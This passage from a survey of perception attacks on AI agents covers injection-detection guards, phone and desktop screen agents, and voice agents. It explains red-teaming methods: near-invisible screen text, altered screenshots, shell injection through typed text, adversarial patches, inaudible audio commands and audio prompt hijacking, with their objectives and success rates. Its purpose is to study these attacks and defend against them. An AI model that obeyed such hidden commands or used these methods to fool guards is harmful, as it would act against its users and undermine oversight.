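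Studies that did not involve attacks confirm that different readers make different errors. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five vision-language models with traditional OCR systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they changed individual characters, every vision-language model strayed further from the displayed text than the traditional systems did. Models can produce fluent text that does not match the page, so a guard's OCR may disagree with the model even when the OCR is more faithful. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) finds that vision-language models read only one layer of two-layer lettering, although people can read both.

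Chen and colleagues compared how well a guard detects the same injections in screenshots and in text. F1, the 0-to-100 score used earlier for extracted fields, here measures how well a detector finds attacks. A false alarm is a clean page that the detector flags.

| Detector | F1, best text format | F1, screenshot | False alarms, screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.2 | 78.7 | 28.1% |
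| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.4 | 37.5 | 6.7% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 93.3 | 6.1% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is the researchers' own pair of small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. They trained it on pages from the same collection, which gives it an advantage. The other three are general models with a detection prompt, and their results show that a model can detect well in text but poorly in screenshots.

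However, the benchmark does not measure the gap between an OCR guard and a model, because none of these detectors uses separate OCR. It also includes only pages where the injection appeared in every format, which excludes text that is in a page's code but invisible in the screenshot.

### Reading with the same model

A builder can try to fix a mismatch between what the guard and the agent read by using the same model for both. In a separate call, the builder asks the model only whether the image contains an injection, and lets the agent proceed if the answer is no. If both calls receive the same image at the same size, the guard should be able to read any text that the agent can.

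Chen and colleagues provide some support for this. They tested 15 models both as detectors and as agents on the same attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it flagged the same injection when asked to look for one. A separate call to the same model might have stopped about three quarters of these failures, but it would have missed the rest. The injections were in page text rather than images, and no attacker had adapted them to evade a guard.

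The cost of checking depends on the number of pages. Checking 1,000 pages cost between $19 and $181 with the frontier models, compared with about $0.18 with BrowseSafe-Guard. For the firm with the invoices, the frontier models would cost 2 to 18 cents per page, which is little compared with a payment to the wrong account. For a browser that checks 200 pages a day for one user, they would cost roughly $4 to $36 a day.

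False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general models but flagged about 14% of clean pages, and a user who gets a false warning on one in seven clean pages will soon start to ignore the warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only about 4% of clean pages, but its scores imply that it missed around a fifth of the attacks.

The guard also shares the model's weaknesses. An adversarial perturbation that makes the model misread an image will probably affect both calls, much as one altered photograph misled both the shopping agent and the checker that used the same captions. The guard is a language model that processes the attacker's text, so an injection can include instructions for the guard. An attacker who can test images on the same public model can keep changing them until they pass the detection prompt and still work on the agent.

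Another shared weakness is in recognising how text looks, which is the best evidence of a hidden instruction. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) finds that vision-language models transcribe text almost perfectly but largely fail to recognise its font, size, colour and style. A guard of this kind might transcribe the merchant's grey line without registering how faint it is, losing the same evidence that the OCR component discarded. Additional training on a small number of examples closed much of the gap for font, size and colour, so a builder could train the guard to report faint text without changing the agent's model.

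A guard can also check a page in several text formats and flag it if any of them triggers an alarm. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-OSS, an open model, caught 74% of attacks with its best single format and 88% with three formats. But this takes three calls instead of one and gives each clean page three chances to cause a false alarm.

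## Phone and desktop agents: attacks on screen reading

Some AI agents operate a whole phone or computer by capturing the screen, working out what is on it, and then tapping, clicking or typing. Their perception components must recognise text and locate items on the screen, and an error in either task can make the agent press the wrong button.

### How a label becomes a tap

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, describe how this works for agents that run on a computer and control an Android phone connected to it:

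1. The user gives the agent a task, such as sending a message to a friend.
2. The agent tells the phone to capture its screen. Most of these agents have the phone save the picture as a file.
3. The agent copies the picture to the computer.
4. A screen parser draws numbered boxes around the buttons, icons and text in the picture.
5. A vision-language model receives the marked picture with the task and a record of earlier actions, and chooses an action, such as tapping element 3.
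6. The agent's software turns this choice into a command, and the phone carries out the tap or enters the text.

The agent then captures the new screen and repeats the cycle until the task is complete.

*Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that designs differ in steps 4 and 5. AppAgent uses numbered boxes based partly on the phone's own list of screen elements. In Mobile-Agent, the model first names the text to tap, and an OCR component then finds it on the screen and supplies the coordinates. VisionTasker converts the whole screen into text, so its language model never receives an image.

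Suppose a user asks Mobile-Agent to open Chrome. The model correctly decides to tap "Chrome", but the OCR component finds the word twice, once under the real Chrome icon and once in the artwork of another app's icon. It recognises each piece of text without its surroundings, so it cannot distinguish a label from lettering in a picture. If it returns the position of the text in the artwork, the agent opens the wrong app. The tap command contains only coordinates, so it doesn't show that they belong to a different app.

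### An icon recognised as another app's name

Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who can put something on the victim's screen, such as an app icon, a wallpaper or part of a web page. The payload can be a readable picture, readable text, slightly misspelt text or a computed perturbation. The attacker may want to steal information, steer the agent's choice or stop the agent from working. Yang and colleagues combined the three sources with these payloads and aims and with different targets within the agent. They judged 34 of the combinations feasible, so the 34 attacks are variations on a few techniques.

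The computed perturbation has to fool two models, because OCR here works in two stages. A localisation model finds the regions that contain text, and a recognition model then outputs the characters in each region. The attacker first adds ordinary-looking text to the icon, then alternates between two objectives:

minimise L_loc(f_loc(x′), f_loc(x₀)) over x′

minimise L_CTC(f_rec(x′), t′) over x′

Here x₀ is the screenshot with the ordinary text on the icon, x′ is the same screenshot with the perturbation, and t′ is the false name, such as "Chrome". The first loss is small when the localisation model, f_loc, still marks the same region as text. The second is the CTC loss from the attacks on document OCR, applied to the recognition model, f_rec, with the false name as the target. The recognition model never receives the region if the localisation model skips it, and nothing prompts the agent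 to tap the icon if the recognition model outputs the original text. When Yang and colleagues used only one loss, the attack never succeeded.

This attack needs white-box access to both OCR models, while the other attacks assume an attacker who knows nothing about the phone, the agent or the task. Yang and colleagues set no limit on the size of the perturbation. They call it imperceptible but report no test of whether people notice it.

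The table compares it with two simpler attacks on Mobile-Agent, using GPT-4o and a public collection of phone screenshots. One pastes in a false app name that people can also read, and the other pastes in a prompt injection, which is a written instruction to the model.

| Location and aim of the attack | Computed perturbation | Visible false name | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| App icon, to make the agent choose the attacker's app | 38% | 35% | 2% |
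| Wallpaper, to steer the agent's choice | 46% | 68% | 20% |
| Wallpaper, to stop the task | 47% | 73% | 88% |

An icon has room for a name but hardly for an instruction, which explains the 2%. The computed perturbation did slightly better than a visible name when placed on the icon but clearly worse when placed on the wallpaper, so its main advantage to the attacker is that people may not notice it.

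Yang and colleagues also tried five attacks with visible payloads on two real phones and a virtual one:

| Attack | Text-based agents | Mobile-Agent | Mobile-Agent-v2 | AppAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False name on an app icon | 50% | 83% | 83% | 0% |
| False name on the wallpaper | 50% | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| Instruction in a product picture | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text that disrupts the agent's software | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
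| Instruction to reveal the user's request | 92% | 33% | 14% | 67% |

AppAgent's numbered boxes protected it completely against false names, because the model chooses a screen element rather than a word that might appear anywhere. But they didn't protect it against instructions, which the model still read in the picture.

Mobile-Agent-v2 has a second model that reviews each action. With the false name on the wallpaper, this model could detect that no app had opened, but it could rarely correct the problem because the coordinates still came from the same OCR component. It was better at detecting instructions unrelated to the user's task.

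The fourth attack exploits an ordinary software fault. Some agents mistook text from the screen for their own control words, such as the one that ends a task. Yang and colleagues point out that developers can fix this by changing how the software interprets the model's output, without improving the model's perception.

Later agents remain vulnerable to deceptive content. *DIBench* (2026) tested injections on AppAgent and three later versions of Mobile-Agent. Without a defence, most attack success rates were between 30% and 50%. A defensive prompt lowered one attack's success rate from 44% to 20% for AppAgent with the model Qwen3-VL, but the same attack's rate rose slightly, from 45% to 47%, for Mobile-Agent-v2 with the older Qwen2.5-VL.

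### Image patches that leave the screen parser's output unchanged

An attacker can also target the model behind the screen parser. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) computed malicious image patches for agents that operate a Windows desktop. Each patch alters part of the screen, either the middle of a wallpaper or a picture in a social media post, and covers about a seventh of the screenshot. When the agent captures the patch in a screenshot, it is designed to make the model output a short program written by the attacker, which the agent then runs.

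In simplified form, the attacker solves

minimise −log p(y | text, resize(mark(s) + δ)) over δ

subject to parse(s + δ) = parse(s) and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where s is the screenshot, δ is the perturbation (zero outside the patch), mark(s) is the screenshot with the parser's numbered boxes drawn on it, and y is the attacker's program. The text includes the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and the parser's description of the screen.

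The first constraint is that the patch must leave the parser's output unchanged, whereas the icon attack needed to change it. The attacker cannot compute gradients through the parser, so he runs it once and treats its boxes and descriptions as fixed. If the patch then caused new boxes, the model would receive a different description from the one used to compute the patch, and a box drawn over the patch would cover part of the perturbation. Aichberger and colleagues checked for this regularly, but it never happened, probably because the perturbation was small. Since the parser's output stays the same, a guard that inspects only the parser's text would miss the attack.

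The perturbation must also work after resizing. The screenshots measured 3,239 by 2,159 pixels, and the agent shrank them before passing them to the model. Aichberger and colleagues therefore included an approximation of the resizer when computing the perturbation.

They tested two programs, one that exhausts the computer's memory and one that opens a pornographic website. An attempt counted as successful only if the model's output matched the program exactly. The agent used versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.2 and, unless stated otherwise, a parser called OmniParser. The ranges in the table cover both programs and both locations, except in the last row, which covers one program on the desktop.

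| Test | Most probable output | Randomly sampled output |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for one request and screen, on new requests | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| The same patch, on new screens | 0% | 0% |
| Patch for many requests and screens, on new ones | 100% | 75–90% |
| The same patch, with a new screen parser as well | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Patch for three models, on a fourth model | 0% | 0% |

To make a patch work on new screens, Aichberger and colleagues computed it over 12 user requests and 12 screenshots at once. The new screens had different desktop icons or different posts further down the page, but the patch stayed in the same place. The patch transferred well to the other parser, which combines an object detector with Tesseract, considering that the attacker had not prepared for it. The patch could also take effect in the middle of a task. In one test, an agent first had to navigate to the social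 media site, and a patch on a new screen then worked 42% or 67% of the time, depending on the program.

The patch did not transfer at all to the fourth model, the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 without the additional training that teaches a model to follow instructions, even though it worked almost every time on the version of the same size with that training. *MIRAGE* (2026), which hides injections in small parts of web pages, also reports limited transfer to closed models and attributes this to its priority on making the changes hard to see.

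Aichberger and colleagues argue that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. But the chance of success varies between users, and the number of victims would depend mainly on how many people ran a model for which the attacker had computed the patch.

They suggest adding a verifier that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action. It would not process the screenshot, so the patch could not affect it directly. They also suggest blurring, cropping or recompressing screenshots, but expect this to make the agent less accurate. They did not test any of these defences.

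### Models that output the coordinates themselves

An agent without a screen parser can still click in the wrong place. Some newer models take a screenshot and an instruction and write out the click position as digits. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) attacked two such models, OS-Atlas and UGround, with white-box access.

Positions in their tests run from 0 to 1,000 in each direction. If a model outputs 850 instead of 950, the click moves by 100 units, but if it outputs 951, the click moves by only one. An ordinary loss treats both errors alike. Ran and Zhao weight each digit by its place value:

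minimise −Σⱼ aⱼ log p(dⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ over δ

where dⱼ is a digit of the position the attacker wants, p(dⱼ) is the probability the model gives it, and aⱼ is 100, 10 or 1 for a three-digit number. The sum covers all the digits in the model's answer.

The perturbation put the click inside the attacker's chosen area in 45% of cases for OS-Atlas and 63% for UGround, compared with about 13% and 16% for the best earlier method. In one example, it moved a click from the quantity field of an order to the checkout button. Simply making the model miss was easier, and succeeded in about three quarters of cases.

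Attackers may not need a perturbation. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) shows examples, including one with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which extra icons on the screen drew clicks away from the correct element.

### Five phone agents and text at 2% opacity

The attacks described above change what is on the screen. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues also examined how the screenshot reaches the model and how the model's answer returns to the phone. They tested seven attacks on five open-source agents (AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA), and at least six worked against each one.

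The attacker needs a malicious app on the phone while the agent is working, and the phone's developer debugging connection must be on. Some attacks also need permissions, such as drawing over other apps or writing to shared storage. The study did not cover iPhones or phone manufacturers' built-in assistants. Zhang told The Hacker News that the team had no evidence of anyone using the techniques outside a controlled setting.

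In the first attack, the malicious app draws almost transparent text over the whole screen. Black text at 2% opacity darkens a white background by only about 5 of 255 brightness levels. Zhang and colleagues showed each of six vision models such text 20 times at each of several opacities. At 2%, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V read it all 20 times, Qwen3-VL-Plus 19 times and AutoGLM-Phone 18 times.

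The test measured whether the models could read a harmless phrase. It is strong evidence that models can read very faint text, as the Comet screenshot had suggested, but it doesn't show how often an agent would follow instructions written that way. Zhang and colleagues did not test human viewers and rely on earlier vision research for their claim that people do not normally see text below about 5% opacity.

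Another attack hides commands in parts of a screenshot that the user can't see on the phone. Phone displays have rounded corners and camera cut-outs, but screenshots are rectangular and include the pixels hidden there. On a Google Pixel 4, one corner leaves almost 80 pixels of hidden width, enough for a short command. All five agents recognised text in this area.

The third attack on perception places a fake login screen over a real app. Every agent entered the user's password in all 20 trials. A person might also be fooled by a convincing copy, but might be more suspicious of an unexpected password request.

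### Changing the screenshot before the agent reads it

Four of the five agents have the phone save each screenshot as a file in storage that other apps can access. A separate command then copies the file to the computer. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the two steps at 50 to 500 milliseconds, averaging about 210. Mobile-Agent-v3 had the longest gap because it deliberately waits half a second.

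A malicious app can watch for the new screenshot file and alter the picture before the agent collects it. This worked in at least 19 of 20 trials on each of the four agents. The user sees nothing unusual because the screen itself never changes. A better recogniser would not help, since the model may already read the altered picture perfectly. MobA avoids the problem by sending the screenshot straight to the computer without saving a file on the phone.

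The attacker can also hide the text in the picture's colour rather than its brightness, since people are less sensitive to small colour differences. Five of the six models reliably read text that differed from its surroundings by one or two colour levels out of 255. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could send such a picture in a chat message, without needing a malicious app, but they did not test this.

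The gap between the screenshot and the resulting click is longer, because the model needs time to choose an action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average gap of 6.5 seconds over 10 desktop tasks. In one attack, a malicious program waited until the agent had taken its screenshot, then placed its own window over the button. The agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, clicked on that window in all 45 trials.

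Xu's defence checks the screen again just before the click, comparing the area around the button, the whole screenshot and the list of open windows. It stopped all 180 attacks that used new windows or notifications, took less than a tenth of a second, and raised no false alarms. It caught almost none of the attacks that changed a web page's code without changing its appearance. The check is designed to detect changes to the screen itself, so it would not reliably expose a screenshot file that an attacker had altered.

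### From the phone's screen to the host computer

The most serious attack runs commands on the computer that controls the phone. To type text on the phone, four of the agents insert the model's text into a phone command and pass the whole line to the computer's shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell treats certain punctuation marks as the end of one command and the start of another. If the model's text contains such a mark, the computer may run what follows as a separate command.

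An attacker can use any of the earlier methods to put text containing a shell command in the screenshot. The model reads the text and outputs it as text to enter on the phone, and the shell executes the command on the computer. In the tests, a harmless command opened the calculator in all 20 trials on each of the four agents.

Zhang and colleagues also combined several attacks on AppAgent, whose user had only asked it to send a message. They used almost invisible text to instruct the agent to wait a few seconds before its next screenshot, which left more time to alter the screenshot file. The agent followed the instruction, and the computer executed a command contained in the altered screenshot. This was a demonstration on one agent, without a success rate for the whole sequence.

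This resembles the SQL injection described earlier, and developers can prevent it in much the same way, by passing the text as a separate argument that the shell never interprets. The model may still follow a hidden instruction and type the wrong message, but that message can no longer run as a command on the computer through this route.

The Hacker News compares the case with Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a framework for building agents, where model output could also reach a shell. Microsoft published two formal vulnerability notices and a fixed version. None of the five phone agents had a published security policy, and Zhang said their maintainers had not replied to the team's private emails. On 17 July, The Hacker News found that the faults it checked for were still in the projects' main code.

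### Which fix addresses which fault

| Attack | Agents affected | Kind of fault | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text over the screen | 5 of 5 | Perception | Adjust the contrast before the model reads the screenshot (partial) |
| Text in hidden corners | 5 of 5 | Perception and display hardware | Cover those areas in the screenshot (workaround) |
| Fake login screen | 5 of 5 | Perception | Check which app is open before and after each action |
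| Altered screenshot file | 4 of 5 | Software | Send the screenshot directly, without a file |
| Other apps receive typed text | 3 of 5 | Software | Restrict which apps can receive it |
| Another app reads typed text through an accessibility permission | 5 of 5 | Phone permissions | Refuse the permission to untrusted apps |
| Model output runs on the computer | 4 of 5 | Software | Keep the text out of the shell |

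The software faults have known, fairly complete fixes, and some agents already use them. MobA sends screenshots directly, and Open-AutoGLM keeps typed text from running as a command, but neither agent does both. Zhang and colleagues recommend isolating memory and deleting temporary files to address the accessibility permission, but these measures would not stop an app that the user has allowed to read text as the agent enters it.

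The fixes for perception are weaker. Zhang and colleagues expect higher contrast to either make faint text visible to people or wash it out. If no person checks the screenshot, only washing it out helps, because the model can already read the text. Blurring faint areas, as PhantomLint does for PDF files, might work better, but it could also make small grey print in ordinary apps unreadable.

Open-AutoGLM has a confirmation prompt that could limit the damage from several of these attacks, but it appears only when the model classifies an action as sensitive, based on a screen the attacker may have altered. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the type of action to decide when confirmation is required. A payment would then need the user's approval even if the text on the screen made it look routine. This would not protect text that another app intercepts, because the agent has already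 sent it by the time the user could object.

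## Voice agents: attacks on speech recognition

A voice agent takes spoken requests and acts on them, for example by sending a message or unlocking a door. Anyone within range of the microphone can add to the audio it receives, as can a television, a video or another person on a call. The dishonest merchant, by contrast, had to get a file into the firm's mailbox.

### What a transcript leaves out

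In one common design, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a language model receives only the transcript. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that this design remains popular because it is modular and works with existing text models. In the other design, the language model receives the sound through an encoder, much as natively multimodal models receive images. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also describes models that convert sound into audio tokens and process them alongside words.

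A text guard behind the speech recogniser can inspect every word that the language model receives. But the transcript of a command to unlock the front door does not show who spoke, whether the voice came from across the room, or what other sounds there were.

A text guard for a direct audio model needs its own speech recogniser. As with a guard's own OCR, the transcript may differ from what the model extracts from the input. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, has a similar problem with these models because its logs record what the simulated user was meant to say, which may differ from what the model extracted from the audio.

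Builders can add components that recover some of the lost information. *Voice Agents* (2026) describes detectors that judge whether speech is addressed to the device, diarisation to work out who spoke when, and speaker verification to compare a voice with a known one. But knowing who spoke does not establish what that person is allowed to do. For example, a correctly identified guest may not be allowed to unlock the door.

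### A command from the television

Suppose a user asks her home assistant for tomorrow's weather. While she is speaking, a character on television tells somebody to unlock the front door. The microphone records both voices in a single signal.

A speech recogniser might drop the quieter voice, garble both, or transcribe both requests one after the other. In the last case, the language model receives two household requests as text, with no sign that they came from different people. The text guard passes both, and the door unlocks. A better text guard would not help, because the user might have said the same words herself.

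A direct audio model receives audio in which the second voice still sounds different and further away, but most models seem to make little use of this. Zhang, Hu and Sun (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?*, built 400 pairs of recordings from synthetic voices. In one recording of each pair, the user starts the conversation and gives a command, while in the other, a bystander gives the same command from further away, after a short pause. The model can use a tool, answer or stay silent, and it should stay silent when the bystander gives the command.

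The best of six models stayed silent for only 14% of the bystander's commands and chose the correct tool for just 53% of the user's. Another model, Step-Audio-R1.1, could recognise commands but responded almost regardless of who gave them. It chose the correct tool for 96% of the user's commands and stayed silent for only 1% of the bystander's.

The voices in this test never overlapped, unlike those in the television example. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) found that most open models were close to chance at telling voices apart, and did worse when speech overlapped. Google's closed Gemini models did much better, but on separate questions that required reasoning about a conversation, even they seemed to rely partly on what the speakers said rather than on their voices. In examples from *Still Between Us?* (2026), GPT-4o-audio-preview merged a third person's interruption with the user's request.

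Training can help. After Zhang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-Omni, on similar cases, it stayed silent for 91.3% of the bystander's commands, up from 0%, and still chose the correct tool for all of the user's nearby commands. However, they did not test it on new voices. They also trained it to ignore distant commands, so it often ignored the user when she sounded far away, as she might in a living room.

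A builder could instead put a detector in front of either design to block speech not meant for the device. But television dialogue was the most common cause of false triggers for the detector in *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026), especially when a character asked a question. The detector could also suppress the real command when two people spoke at once.

### From distorted commands to computed ones

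Unlike the television character, an attacker could play a command deliberately and disguise it. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues distorted spoken commands until people could no longer understand them but speech recognisers still could. These commands worked over the air, from a loudspeaker to a phone, although people could hear the noise. In 2018, Carlini and David Wagner computed perturbations that made DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser, output any sentence they chose, while the recording sounded almost unchanged. They had white-box access and used the CTC loss, as Song and Shmatikov did for printed text. The attack worked only when the recogniser received the digital file directly. To work through a loudspeaker, such a perturbation also has to survive the room's echo and the microphone's distortion.

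### Predicting the next words of live speech

Carlini and Wagner's attack also needs the complete recording, so it can't be used while someone is still talking. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this. The system records and transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech, and a language model, Llama 3, predicts the next words. A neural network then uses the recorded sound and this text to produce a three-second perturbation for the speech that follows.

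They trained the network to make the correct transcript as improbable as possible:

maximise L_CTC(f(x + δ), t), subject to 10 log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²) ≥ 20

Here x is the speech, δ the perturbation, f the speech recogniser and t the correct text. The constraint limits the perturbation's energy to 1% of the speech's energy. The attacker cannot choose the false text, so the method can disrupt a transcript but cannot insert a specific command, such as one to unlock a door.

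The attack targeted Wav2Vec 2.0, an open speech recogniser with a word error rate of about 2%. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. The attack raised the rate to 35.6% in the best case, when the attack system recorded one second of speech and injected the perturbation with no delay. But the attack system needs about 0.6 seconds to compute a perturbation. With a delay of half a second or one second, the error rate was between 11% and 21%.

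The delay also removes most of the benefit of the text. Without a delay, the error rate averaged 27.9% with the text and 15.6% for the same network without it. Averaged over the two delays, the rates were about 18% with the text and 16% without it. The prediction may not need to be accurate, because the network usually did better with Llama's guess at the upcoming words than with the speech recogniser's own transcript of them.

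The perturbations still worked to some extent on HuBERT, a related speech recogniser, but had almost no effect on Whisper-small, which has a different design. Xie and colleagues never trained the attack on Whisper itself, so Whisper might not resist an attacker who did. They tested only digital files and did not test any defences.

### Recordings that work whatever the user asks

An attacker who can prepare a recording in advance has more control. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (April 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues attacked models that take audio directly. In their scenario, a user gives the model a recording, such as a piece of music or a meeting, and asks it to summarize the recording or perform some other task. The attacker can alter the recording but does not know what the user will ask.

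Their method, AudioHijack, makes the model begin its response with text the attacker has chosen, such as a call to a tool. In simplified form, it solves

minimise E_c[−log p(r | x′, c)] + α‖x′ − x ∗ h₀‖ + β max(κ − W, 0) over x′

where x is the original recording, x′ the altered one, c the user's request and r the response the attacker wants. The first term averages over 100 sample requests, so that the attack does not depend on one particular wording.

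The second term keeps the change hard to notice. The method filters short pieces of the recording, rather than adding noise, so that the change resembles the echo of a room. The penalty grows as x′ moves away from x ∗ h₀, the original recording with a natural echo.

In the third term, W measures how much attention the model gives to the altered recording while producing the response. Attention weights determine how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. If W falls below the minimum, κ, the penalty pushes it up, so that the user's request has less influence. The constants α and β set the importance of the second and third terms.

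Some models convert sound into discrete audio tokens, a step with no usable gradient. For these models, AudioHijack approximates the choice of token with differentiable random sampling.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 13 models, using 15-second recordings and 100 new requests for each target response. The average success rate across types of misbehaviour was 79% to 96%. On one model, perturbations computed for a single request succeeded with new requests 18% to 65% of the time, while those computed over many requests succeeded at least 77% of the time. Altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording stopped a small model from processing the recording properly in 58% of cases, and altering 30 seconds did so in 89%.

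The team then sent recordings that had worked on their own copies of open models to commercial versions from Microsoft and Mistral. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool use in 58% of cases on Microsoft's model, 65% on Mistral's small model, and 41% on a larger Mistral model with the same audio encoder but a different language model. These rates would have been lower if the test had included recordings that failed on the open models.

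The evidence that people would not notice the change is weaker. The researchers used computed measures of sound quality instead of asking listeners, and they compared the altered recording with a version that already had an echo. They also sent the files directly to the models, so the results do not show that the attack would work if the audio were played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

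### Speaking at the same time as the user

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) studies an attacker who plays a command while the user is talking. The attacker knows nothing about the model's parameters and can only add sound. The tests covered 11 models that take audio directly and eight scenarios, including smart homes, payments and navigation.

Liu and colleagues disguised the command in ten ways. Two use ultrasound or very high frequencies that people can hardly hear. A microphone can turn ultrasound back into ordinary speech because its response is not perfectly linear, so this does not require the resampling error described earlier. Five distort the command to resemble background noise. The remaining three leave it audible but hard to follow, by speeding it up or using a dialect or a foreign language. Before the command, the attacker adds a phrase that imitates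 a system message or the end of the previous task.

The table gives attack success rates averaged over the 11 models, with and without the defence described below.

| Disguise | No defence | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 82% | 34% |
| High frequency | 71% | 2% |
| Pulses | 76% | 25% |
| Noise-like texture | 49% | 6% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 33% | 2% |
| Inverted frequencies | 8% | 1% |
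| Whisper | 6% | 1% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Faster speech | 42% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's command most often, in 69% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so least often, in 27%, but it carried out only 42% of the user's requests even without an attack, so its low rate may reflect limited ability rather than resistance to the attack. The attack also reduced the share of the user's requests that the models carried out, from an average of 76% to 25%.

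These figures come from a simulated environment that recorded which tools the models called, and another model helped judge the results. The physical tests were smaller. With a loudspeaker half a metre away, average success fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the microphone to 28% when it was at a right angle. The foreign-language attack worked in 10 of 12 trials at two to five metres.

Liu and colleagues also tested a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with 20 volunteers. Ultrasonic commands required specialised equipment, but they succeeded about 60% of the time and few volunteers noticed them. The volunteers often noticed speech in a dialect without understanding it.

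### Separating the voices

The defence, Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), examines the sound before the agent acts on it:

1. A separation model splits the recording into a main voice and a possible second source. If the second source is too quiet, CADV ignores it.
2. Another model converts each source into a list of numbers that describes the voice. If the two lists are not similar enough, CADV treats the sources as different speakers.
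3. A speech recogniser transcribes the second source. CADV checks that the text is long enough and is more than laughter or filler words.

CADV blocks the input only if the second source passes all three tests. It does not need an advance recording of the user's voice, which is useful for shared devices. In tests on one model, it reduced attack success more than two defensive prompts did.

The third step checks whether the second source contains any speech, whether or not it is a command. In the living room, CADV might stop the television from unlocking the door, but it might also block the question about the weather because a newsreader was talking. This fits the tests on harmless requests, where the false alarm rate was at most 1.5% at a station, in traffic, on a bus and in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room.

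Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases. But if the agent accepts a spoken "yes" from any voice, an attacker could supply that too. Confirmation on the user's phone would avoid this problem.

### Detection when the attacker knows about it

CADV relies on the attacker sounding different from the user. Liu and colleagues expect it to be less reliable if an attacker replays or clones the user's voice, and leave tests of such attacks to future work. CADV would probably not detect AudioHijack, because an altered piece of music contains no second speaker to separate.

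Chen and colleagues tried several other defences against AudioHijack. Adding a warning and examples of attacks to the prompt had little effect on most attacks. Asking the model whether its response matched the user's request detected 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms. They also adapted WaveGuard, which distorts a recording slightly and checks whether the model's output changes. It detected attacks little better than guessing would, possibly because the attack's echo-like changes to the audio survived the distortion.

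The best detector checked the attention that AudioHijack relies on, flagging unusual patterns in how the model divided it between the recording and the user's request. It caught 93% of altered recordings, and 98% of its alarms were correct. Chen and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack by lowering κ, the minimum attention in the objective. The detector caught only 69% of these recordings, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. This was a mild adaptation, since the attacker changed one setting and did not optimise directly against the detector. The defence also needs access to the model's attention weights, which customers of closed models usually do not have.

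### Which design is more robust?

A fair comparison would put the same language model behind a speech recogniser and behind an audio encoder, then attack both with the same sounds. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Xie et al. attacked speech recognisers, while Chen et al. and Liu et al. attacked direct audio models. The three studies also measured different kinds of success.

The closest comparison, *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026), used ordinary noise rather than attacks. It tested four direct audio models against pipelines built on the speech recogniser Whisper, three of which had the same language models as the direct designs. When background chatter was as loud as the speech, the strongest pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on tasks where the words alone were enough. On two of those tasks, the direct models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points. *Bias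 in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) ran two models on both audio and transcripts, and found that transcribing first gave more consistent answers across accents, languages and speakers' genders.

Resistance to chatter may not carry over to a perturbation computed for Whisper. But Billa's analysis suggests that direct audio models have less of an advantage over pipelines than their design implies. One of them, Ultravox, gave nearly the same answers as the matching pipeline. When both sorted a news story into the wrong topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Billa also recovered words of the transcript from inside the models and found that the models depended on this internal text to answer. A direct model may therefore rely mainly on the words, as a pipeline does, without producing a transcript that a text guard could inspect.

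A pipeline can still use the evidence in the sound by checking the speaker and the source on the original recording before transcribing it and passing the text to a guard. In the television example, the audio check could find that a second voice gave the command to unlock the door, which the guard could not detect from the text.

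## Agents that check evidence before acting

A guard that searches for malicious instructions will miss a false total on an invoice. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes an agent that requires evidence for the facts behind an action. The paper points out that a model can cause harm without obeying an attacker, because it may act on incorrect information about a page or document. In the proposed design, the language model may suggest a payment, but its own statement that the total is €7,840.00 does not count as evidence. Separate programs, called verifiers, must confirm the relevant facts in a fixed format.

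### What a certificate states

Each piece of evidence is a certificate with eight fields: the type of fact, its value, the region of the page, the source, the verifier that issued it, the verifier's confidence, the time, and a trust label. In one example, an OCR verifier reports the text "Pay Vendor A" with a confidence of 0.93 and labels it as untrusted visual content. The certificate records only that the verifier read these words in that region of the page, not that anyone should pay Vendor A.

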